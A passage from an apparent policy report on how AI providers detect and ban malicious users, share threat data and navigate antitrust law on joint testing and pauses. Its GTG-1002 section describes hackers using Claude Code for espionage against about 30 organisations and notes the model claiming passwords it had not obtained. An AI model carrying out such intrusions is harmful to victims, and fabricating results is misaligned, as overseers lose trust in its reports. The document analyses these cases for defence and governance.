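Warnings matter even more if the user uses all five providers at once. If each provider is equally likely to catch him at any moment, the first ban comes after 12 days on average and the last after about four and a half months. If the first provider to ban him warns the others, he loses access to all five at that point.

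OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes real groups that switch between models at different points in their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that one of them, probably Russian, had come back to write prompts for other companies' video models. Recognising a returning user is difficult, so warnings will not always work. If each of the other four providers recognised the fraudster only half the time, he would still get about six months of access on average by using them one after another.

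If an open-weight model is good enough for his fraud, he can download it and run it on his own computer, where no provider monitors him. The five bans then no longer limit how long he can use AI, whether or not developers warn each other. They still keep him from using better models until open-weight models catch up. This matters if his crime needs the best available model, but romance scams probably don't.

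### Takedowns on hosting sites

Hosting platforms have less control over misuse than providers because people download models and run them elsewhere. A platform has a model's files and description but no record of how people use it, so it has to judge the model alone, often after a complaint. It can add a warning, require people to request access, or remove the model. None of these steps affects copies that people have already downloaded, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan.

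A takedown is most useful when a model's description makes a harmful purpose obvious, because it stops newcomers from finding the model through a search. It is a poor remedy for a general-purpose model that only some people abuse, since the platform would have to withdraw the model from everyone, including people who use it for defence.

Platforms could warn one another by sharing digital fingerprints of the files they remove, which would reveal exact copies uploaded elsewhere. Companies already detect images of child sexual abuse this way. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house, 12,614 of which came from matching uploads against known material (Anthropic, 2026). Platforms would disagree much more often about which models to remove than about these images, which nearly everyone agrees are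 illegal.

### GTG-1002

In November 2025 Anthropic published the best-known case of a developer catching spies on its own service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded.

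Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It estimated that Claude had carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also made things up, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the work would have taken about ten people without Claude, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*.

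Outsiders could check very little of this. The report named no victims and gave no indicators of compromise, the traces that defenders search for in their own records, such as the address of an attacker's computer. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without these traces, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont found nothing in the report that a defender could act on. Anthropic did not answer requests for technical details from the news site BleepingComputer, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces.

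Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. That helps those organisations but not, for example, a hospital without an agreement. Keeping indicators private can be sensible, since attackers can also learn from published ones what investigators know. American agencies still publish indicators from Chinese espionage campaigns because so many potential victims need them.

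As evidence of a link to China, Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese operations, targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security, and the hackers' habit of keeping office hours and taking weekends off. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch it, and suggested that the group wanted attention. She offered no direct evidence for that motive, but her point about alternatives is important because a government that can build its own models loses little from a ban.

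The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) later repeated Anthropic's account in a letter asking the company to testify, and MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* added it to a catalogue of attacks that security staff consult. Neither independently confirms it. Anthropic's claim that it found and banned a serious group of hackers is easy to believe, because admitting that spies had used its product was embarrassing. Its estimate of how much Claude did by itself deserves more caution, because that figure is also advertising for the model's abilities.

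### The reports of 2026

Anthropic has since given defenders more information. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and includes indicators of compromise for several of them. One case concerns Russian-speaking spies who targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Microsoft had described one of their methods in July, so readers could compare the two companies' accounts, but they still had to rely on Anthropic for what the spies had asked Claude to do.

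The report also shows that an attacker may now need little skill or backing. Anthropic traced one operation against about fifty organisations to a group in China that included two undergraduates, and concluded that an attack's sophistication no longer reveals much about who is behind it. In October 2025 OpenAI had been more reassuring, saying that malicious users were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Models improved considerably in the eleven months between the reports, so both statements could be true. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and warned that they were not typical, so they don't show how common such attacks are.

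Other developers can learn from these reports what to look for, but the reports appear too late to warn them about particular users. Some of the activity in the September report was already nine months old when it was published. A provider that the same user might turn to next needs a private warning right away.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, set up a channel for such messages in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* presented the arrangement, which is voluntary. Signatories can share three kinds of information:

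| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways in which people have got past a model's safeguards, or corrupted its training data |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods and technical traces of their activity |
| Capabilities of concern | Signs that a model could help with biological weapons or cyber attacks, or act dangerously on its own |

The Frontier Model Forum later reported in a *Progress Update* that its members had shared information of all these kinds and had used it to make their models safer. The update does not give the number of warnings or describe a case in which one company's warning led another to close an account. Nobody outside the Forum can therefore tell whether the fraudster in the example would now be stopped after two months instead of ten.

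The best-documented use of the channel protects the members' own business. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect Chinese competitors that copied their models through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. The companies argue that copied models may lack safeguards, which is a real safety concern, but they also lose customers to the copies.

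Using the Forum against distillation fits the companies' incentives, because every member expects to recover some of its own revenue. When a provider bans a fraudster, however, the benefit of warning its rivals goes mostly to them and to his future victims. The provider spends staff time on the warning, reveals that criminals used its product and may worry about privacy law. Frontier Model Forum (2026) has asked for clearer protections for companies that share. To judge the Forum as a means of self-policing, we therefore need to know whether its members also warn one another about users who harm only outsiders, which the public record doesn't show.

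Some important developers are also outside it. The founders did not include xAI or any Chinese company, and the Forum was still planning a pilot with other frontier companies when it issued its update. Chinese developers have little reason to trust a channel that American rivals use against them. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of copying its models. Yet a criminal banned by a California company can open an account with a Chinese provider or download an open-weight model, and many of those models are Chinese.

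In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations, convened by Nvidia, proposed a broader exchange called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Companies would use it to confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving both open and proprietary systems. Such an exchange could have helped with the early signs of trouble at OpenAI that summer, but it is meant for learning from failures, not for sharing the names of malicious customers. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for a centre where developers and the government would pool intelligence about AI threats, because their present arrangements are improvised.

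### Checking customers in advance

A provider can also try to keep malicious people from using its most dangerous capabilities. Banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account, and AI providers can do the same before letting someone use a model that finds serious software flaws. Anthropic's strictest checks limit access to vetted organisations, as with Mythos Preview.

Checks on ordinary users are lighter. In 2026, Anthropic began asking some people to prove their identity. According to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), the request may appear when a user tries to access certain capabilities. The blog post *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* (2026) says that from 8 July the company could require a photo ID and a selfie from users with personal accounts if it suspected them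 of abuse or of being underage.

A provider may know little about its customers. In June, for example, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone and said this was the only way to comply, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic blocks most advanced AI models after US bars foreign use* (2026).

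Identity checks deter people who fear being traced and make it easier to recognise someone whom another provider has banned, but even a perfect check can't reveal what a person intends. Such a check would not have raised much suspicion about the two Chinese undergraduates, because they were studying computing and one had been an intern at a security company.

Criminals also use accounts that have already passed the checks. Anthropic found that one group of extortionists had stolen a customer's API key, the code that lets a company's software use a model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A political hacker used only stolen keys for a month-long campaign. In both cases the requests appeared to come from legitimate customers. A provider can disable a stolen key, but banning the whole account also punishes the customer whose key was stolen.

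### Wrongful bans

Anthropic's ban counts have risen steeply:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Most of the people banned were probably not criminals. Anthropic (2025) attributed its bans in early 2025 to breaches of its usage policy. Since then, Anthropic (2026) has also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on which countries it serves, so the totals may include many people whose only breach was using its services from an unsupported country.

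The 42,000 successful appeals are a small fraction of all bans, but they are the best available minimum for the number of mistakes, because many people who are wrongly banned will not appeal. The rise in the success rate suggests that Anthropic's bans became less accurate as their number grew, although the company may instead have become more willing to admit errors.

A mistaken ban is a nuisance for someone who uses a chatbot to plan holidays, but it can stop a small company whose product depends on one model. Warnings make mistakes worse. If one of five providers wrongly bans a security researcher and the other four act on its warning without checking, she loses access to all five. Each recipient should treat a warning as a reason to investigate, and the sender should correct the warning if an appeal succeeds. The Forum has published no explanation of how a person could find out that a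 member had reported her.

People can't challenge a restriction they don't know about. In June 2026, after a backlash, Anthropic agreed to tell users when it refused their requests or gave them a weaker answer on national security grounds (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This notice may also help malicious users a little, but honest users gain much more.

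### When to tell the police

In June 2025, OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user after its systems flagged her account for violent content. About eight months later, Canadian police say, she killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting* (2026) reports that roughly a dozen OpenAI employees had debated the account and some had urged the company's leaders to alert the police, but the company decided not to.

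OpenAI's rule was to refer a user to the police only if there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It told CityNews that referring too many people would harm their privacy, and that an unannounced police visit can be distressing (*Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026). Lawsuits filed since then claim that its global affairs team overruled advice to warn the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026). British Columbia has also sued the company for failing to give a warning (Tech Times, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

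The privacy argument against referring users to the police is serious. Suppose a provider flags 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten belong to people who will attack someone. Under a strict rule, the provider refers 50 accounts to the police, including three of the ten. Under a looser rule, it refers 2,000, including eight of the ten. The looser rule identifies five more attackers but also sends the police to 1,945 more harmless people, some of them novelists or teenagers in distress.

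The word "imminent" makes OpenAI's rule too narrow. A chatbot company will rarely learn the date of an attack, and the police can do the most about a credible threat when they learn of it early. Under a better rule, the company would refer credible threats to the police whether or not they were imminent, and trained assessors would make the decision rather than staff who manage the company's image. The ban did not prevent the shooting, because it only took away the suspect's access to the chatbot. Nobody can say whether a referral would have prevented it.

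Users also need to know how readily a company will give their conversations to the police. *Anthropic Introduces ID Verification for Personal Claude Accounts* says Anthropic used to require a formal subpoena and now requires only its own "good faith belief" that sharing is justified. If so, the company could act faster in an emergency, but no judge would have to approve the disclosure beforehand.

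### Insiders with legitimate access

A malicious insider is someone who abuses access he was meant to have. He might work for the developer, an outside evaluator, or a customer the developer has approved. He passes every identity check because he is who he claims to be.

The risk of abuse grows with the number of people who have access. Project Glasswing had about 200 partner organisations after its expansion in June 2026. To use invented rates as an illustration, if 20 people at each could use the model and one person in 10,000 would abuse it, the chance that the programme included at least one such person would be about one in three. A programme can therefore vet its partners carefully and still admit somebody dangerous. Embedded evaluators also add to the number of people with access, but they make it more likely that someone will notice a malicious insider at the company they inspect.

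Monitoring his requests may not reveal him either, because an employee can ask for the same things whether he plans to repair flaws or sell them. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into. He would have looked like a helpful researcher to those companies. An employer can compare the flaws a model finds with the flaws the employee reports, and ask him about any he didn't report. It should also keep the records for this comparison where he can't alter them.

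Outsiders are trying to hack their way to the kind of access that authorized employees already have. In 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal broke into one AI vendor's test system and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed.

The greatest danger comes from the few insiders who can access a model's weights. A developer can require two people to approve any copying of the weights and can record every attempt. If an insider copies them anyway, firing him and closing his accounts will not recover the weights, and anyone he gives them to can use the model without an account.

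## Competition law and agreements between rivals

AI companies cooperate with their competitors when they warn one another about a thief, test each other's models or agree to slow down. Such cooperation is suspect under American competition law, usually called antitrust law, because rivals that stop competing often harm their customers. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

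### How courts judge an agreement

Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement per se, meaning without asking whether they did any good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, identifies output restrictions as the category that matters most for AI safety. If rivals agree to hold back their models, they limit what customers can buy, and a court that applied the per se rule would not consider whether the delay had prevented a disaster.

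The rule of reason might not protect them either. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead discusses *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case. An engineers' association had banned competitive bidding and argued that price competition would endanger public safety. The court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The best argument for a joint slowdown is similar, because it also holds that competition is dangerous, as in the two-lab race described earlier. Companies would have a better chance in court arguing that their agreement improved the product, for example by giving customers safety tests they could trust.

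Section 1 does not apply to a company that acts alone. If five companies each delay a model after seeing others do so, they have not broken Section 1, even if each hoped the rest would follow. But companies can make an agreement without writing it down. Anthropic has said it would expect to pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. By itself, that statement is unilateral. If a rival replied that it accepted those terms, the exchange would begin to look like an offer and acceptance.

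OpenAI's charter has a similar difficulty. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building highly capable AI before OpenAI does. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing on its own but would presumably need the other project's consent to assist it.

Many parties can also take companies to court. The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue too. Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust cases and can recover three times their losses.

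### From threat data to a joint pause

The legal risk rises as rivals move from exchanging facts to restricting what they sell. Sharing threat data is the safest arrangement, because a warning that describes a fraudster's methods and IP addresses reveals nothing to competitors about prices or business plans. The risk grows if the warning includes what ordinary customers pay, or if the companies agree to ban anyone whom one of them bans. Such an agreement could amount to a group boycott, especially when the banned customer is a competing developer. Having each company investigate a warning and make its own decision is therefore legally safer and fairer to the customer.

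Joint testing carries somewhat more risk because testers learn about a rival's product. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used models already on sale. Felstead (2026) suggests in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that they may have done this because they feared regulators, though neither company has confirmed it. Tests of unreleased models would be more useful, but they could reveal what a competitor was about to launch and when. The companies could reduce that risk by having an outside evaluator run the tests and send each company only the safety findings.

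The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act already favours joint research. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and plaintiffs can recover only their actual losses. The law covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

A common release standard comes closer to such a restriction. Suppose five companies agree not to release a model until it has passed a particular test for help with biological weapons. Courts generally judge the work of standard-setting organisations under the rule of reason. A published test that any developer may adopt would be fairly easy to defend, but a binding promise to keep models that fail it off the market would be harder. A standard can also keep out competitors. If the test costs $5 million, it will be a minor expense for a frontier developer but may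 prevent a new company from entering the market.

Courts are more lenient towards a restriction that serves a real joint project than towards a "naked" one that stands alone. Mondaq's *Collaborations In The Chemicals Industry* applies this distinction to chemical companies. By the same reasoning, two AI companies could more easily defend a promise not to release a model during a two-week joint test than a promise simply to delay a release by two weeks.

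A coordinated pause is the riskiest of the four arrangements. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then learn of the failure and stop work on similar models until the danger has been investigated and reduced. The legal risk depends on what makes them stop:

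| Why the other developers pause | Legal risk in Felstead's analysis |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They have signed a contract with one another | High, because a court may condemn it per se |
| Each has a separate contract with the same auditor | Somewhat lower than with a direct contract, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
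| A law requires it | None under antitrust law |

For a pause to be credible, developers need to notify each other, check that everyone has stopped and penalise those who cheat. A plaintiff could show a court the documents from each step as evidence of an agreement.

An agreement between AI companies to pause development might avoid the per se rule. In a 1984 case about college football, the Supreme Court declined to apply the rule because teams must agree on rules before they can play. The Court has also been reluctant to apply it to types of arrangement that judges have little experience with. AI companies could argue that judges have little experience with agreements to pause, but the football comparison is weak because companies can build models without such an agreement.

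### The objection to Project Glasswing

Sharing can also raise competition concerns when it gives the participants an advantage over their rivals. Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, argues that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, could violate section 1. The partners exchange technical information and best practices, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. They also have a tool that their competitors lack, so Google could secure its browser before other browser makers could secure theirs, and CrowdStrike, a large security company, could get ahead of smaller firms.

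Singh notes that some critics call the alarm about Mythos a marketing gimmick, and she cites OpenAI's warnings about GPT-2 as an earlier false alarm. She wants the Justice Department to check that partners use the model only for security, that the exclusivity lasts no longer than necessary, and that the partners' best practices don't become a barrier to other firms.

Singh's concern about exclusion is reasonable, but its strength depends largely on who chose the partners. A company is normally free to choose its customers, so Anthropic is in a stronger legal position if it selected the partners alone than if Google or CrowdStrike helped decide whom to leave out. The programme's expansion to about 150 more organisations also weakens the charge that it protects a small circle. Still, the smaller competitors she describes are at a real disadvantage even if nobody has broken the law, and a public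 application procedure would reduce it.

### Subscribers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his essay on slowing AI development, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They want to represent paid subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, and that this made the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*).

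The plaintiffs say the companies made most of this agreement in public on 12 September. Amodei proposed the slowdown, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they agreed the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs accept that AI is dangerous, and their lead lawyer warned that it "could kill us all" if private agreements governed its safety. They object to rivals settling the matter privately, but not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal on AI* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".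 This argument closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

The public evidence looks thin. The July statement asked the government to support a global slowdown, a request the plaintiffs themselves regard as lawful. The September exchange is more useful to them because it contains a proposal and favourable replies from direct rivals. But rivals can agree that their industry should slow down without promising to do so, and the reported statements don't specify a model, date or limit on computing power. Amodei also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations, which suggests he thought the companies still needed permission to hold them. Altman's reply that OpenAI need not "wait for an antitrust exemption" helps the plaintiffs a little, although he was talking about giving the public confidence in AI safety. Private messages that set out a timetable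 would make their case much stronger.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the slowdown happened and cost them money. Suppose 10 million subscribers each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that an illegal slowdown made a year's subscription worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber has lost $12, for a total of $120 million, and tripled damages would be $360 million. The plaintiffs could not recover money for a delay that a company chose by itself, such as one caused by a failed internal test.

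None of the four companies immediately responded when the Associated Press asked for comment the day after the filing. SpaceXAI later tried to separate its part of the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI's part. That decision did not settle whether the companies had made an illegal agreement.

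By then the companies also faced the opposite demand. On 12 November a group of nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). A company could satisfy both groups by stopping on its own, but that choice hurts a company in a race the most.

### Does legal uncertainty deter cooperation?

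Even the risk of a weak lawsuit can affect what a company's lawyers allow. If joint testing creates a 1 per cent chance of a $360 million judgment, its expected cost is $3.6 million before legal fees. A company that values the tests at $2 million will decline to take part, even if they are worth far more to the public. If clearer law cut the chance to 0.5 per cent, the expected cost would fall to $1.8 million and the tests could go ahead.

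Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this kind of caution is common. An engineer who finds a flaw that affects several companies' models may need to warn the others quickly, but a lawyer may need a long time to check whether the engineer may do so. Small companies have less money for such reviews. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that its members were cautious even about discussing how to identify the copying of their models through distillation, and that antitrust concerns had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

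Countering distillation might require the sort of agreement between rivals that worries competition lawyers. If three companies have similar models and only one restricts access, a foreign competitor can copy either of the other two. All three would have to restrict access together, which resembles an agreement to limit output. Companies would have a similar problem if they wanted to give the government longer to examine new models than the 30 days called for in a recent executive order. A company might lose customers if it waited alone, but agreeing with its rivals to wait might lead to a lawsuit.

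Companies also lost an official source of reassurance in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines explained how officials would analyse a joint project and described "safety zones" for projects unlikely to harm competition, though they did not mention AI. The agencies said the guidelines relied on outdated policy and no longer reflected the law. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

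Most of the evidence that legal uncertainty deters cooperation comes from people with an interest in changing the law. The Just Security article discloses that its writers developed a proposal for such a law and advised the sponsors of the current bill. It also admits that competition and personal rivalry may limit cooperation. Two well-known examples of cooperation, the Forum's information-sharing agreement and the tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, came after the agencies had withdrawn the guidelines. Legal uncertainty therefore did not prevent all useful cooperation, but Meserole's testimony is good evidence that it narrowed what companies would discuss.

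### The case against an exemption

After Amodei's essay, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. An analysis on the legal site Mondaq collects reactions from four current and former officials. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use the combination to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, his predecessor as FTC chair, argued that existing laws deal with dangerous or untested products.

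Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that companies could make safe products without coordinating and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the division, also thought the law was flexible enough. He invited laboratories with specific concerns to discuss them with him.

Their position is convincing for threat data and joint testing, where the law already allows considerable cooperation, but less convincing for a pause. Kanter is right that a company can make its own product safe without its rivals' help, but it cannot prevent a disaster caused by a rival that keeps racing. Woodward's invitation would help a company that feared his department, but customers filed the September lawsuit, and he cannot stop them from suing.

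Politicians and lawyers outside the agencies are also wary. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Most of the antitrust experts on a panel consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but saw value in official guidance. One said industries had long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another warned that if officials excused lost competition for the sake of safety, they would face pressure to excuse it for other social goals.

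### Letters, guidance and Schiff's bill

A company can already describe a planned collaboration to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This process suits a joint test or a precise release standard, because officials can examine the terms and insist on safeguards. But it often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. The department acted faster during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it cleared cooperation between medical suppliers. That precedent offers limited support for a pause, because the suppliers were trying to produce more and AI companies would be agreeing to produce less. A letter also does not prevent a later government case or a private lawsuit.

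New guidance could help many companies at once. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a policy statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The statement covered technical details such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not competitively sensitive information such as prices, output or business plans. A similar statement on AI could cover warnings about malicious users and the exchange of test results. It would not cover agreements on release dates or the pace of development unless the agencies went well beyond the 2014 model. The agencies are already revising the withdrawn guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), so they could use the revision to address AI directly.

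Courts may find such guidance persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. In 2015 Congress therefore added a statutory exemption for sharing cyber threat information. In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed a similar exemption for AI. The bill by Schiff and Banks, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists six risks:

- theft, copying or hostile use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that threatens national security
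- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these dangers
- unauthorised access that creates one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries

Companies could exchange information and help one another to reduce these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI if they first notified the Justice Department of the specific risk and the planned restriction. The table compares the three remedies, assuming the guidance followed the 2014 statement closely.

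| Arrangement | Business review letter | New guidance | Schiff and Banks's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat data | Yes, for a standing arrangement, but too slow for a single urgent warning | Yes | Yes, for the listed risks |
| Joint testing | Yes | Partly, for technical findings | Yes, for the listed risks |
| Common release standard | Possibly, if the terms are precise | No, if it restricts releases | Yes, after notice if it restricts releases |
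| Coordinated pause | Only if the department accepts that such a pause can be lawful | No | Yes, after notice |

The bill is narrower than the table may suggest. It would not cover a warning about an ordinary romance scam, although sharing such a warning carries little legal risk. A company relying on the exemption would also have to prove in court that it acted in good faith and exclusively to reduce a listed risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its conduct serving another purpose. This could be difficult for a laboratory that joined a pause partly because it was falling behind. The company might not learn whether it was protected until after an expensive lawsuit.

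The bill's controls on a pause are weaker in other ways. The companies would have to give notice but would not need approval, and the pause would have no fixed end date. The notice would be secret, so customers and excluded competitors might never see the reason for the pause. The Justice Department could ask a court to stop a good-faith pause that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, but the exemption would still protect a pause that reduced those risks but greatly harmed consumers. The bill expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts from its protection for sharing information, but not from its protection for pauses.

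Felstead's more careful proposal would amend the joint-research law to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent, time-limited process open to review. Those conditions would improve the Schiff bill and still allow a pause. The companies could publish a notice with dangerous technical details removed, and renew an expired pause if they still had evidence of the danger.

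New guidance is the best first step for sharing threat data and testing jointly, because the agencies can issue it without Congress and revise it as the technology changes. A binding pause needs a statute, since neither a letter nor guidance can prevent private lawsuits. Schiff and Banks's bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect companies from European competition law, which also prohibits agreements that restrict competition. European Union officials don't have to prove a formal agreement. Evidence of a concerted practice or an exchange of information can be enough, as Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) explains in a discussion of pricing software. Public statements like those of 12 September could therefore attract attention in Europe even if an American court found no agreement, although officials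 would still have to show that the companies had coordinated their conduct.

European rules are more favorable to joint research. A 2023 regulation, which Felstead quotes, says such cooperation is most likely to bring progress when companies contribute complementary skills or assets. Joint safety testing fits that description much better than an agreement to stop research.

Private claims can also be far larger than a European fine. In 2020 the European Commission fined several buyers of ethylene, a chemical used to make plastics, a total of €260 million for coordinating how they negotiated prices. By mid-2026 sellers were reportedly claiming more than €10 billion in damages from the buyers.

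## Government enforcement behind self-policing

Competition law can prevent rivals from restraining one another, but a government can also strengthen their restraint by punishing a company that ignores a rule the others keep. Many people who study industry think self-policing works only when a state is ready to do this. Two attempts at self-policing by scientists and two by industries offer a rough test of that view.

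### Physicists and biologists

In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, realised that splitting uranium might start a chain reaction and so make a bomb possible. He and a few others asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France not to publish their measurements, because German physicists would read them. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published in *Nature* that spring. The Americans then released their own papers, so a single group's refusal defeated this attempt at secrecy, as the unilateralist's curse would predict.

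A second attempt in 1940 went better, mainly because journal editors joined it. The physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to which American editors sent papers on fission, and it could ask an author to wait. Nobody could fine an author who said no. Even so, Enrico Fermi's finding that pure graphite would work in a reactor stayed out of print. German physicists had tested impure graphite, wrongly rejected it and spent the war short of heavy water, the alternative. (Secrecy left a trace of its own. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.)

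By then the American government had taken over the research, so nobody knows how long voluntary secrecy would have lasted. The war also made secrecy easier to maintain, because it gave most of the physicists involved a common enemy.

The biologists' pause on recombinant DNA in 1974–75 also held without formal penalties, but for less than a year and among the few laboratories that could do the work. Lasting enforcement came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In 1976 the NIH turned the principles agreed at Asilomar into guidelines for everyone who took its money. After Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without his university's approval, he lost federal grants and resigned as head of his division. The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal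 money, though many said they would comply.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

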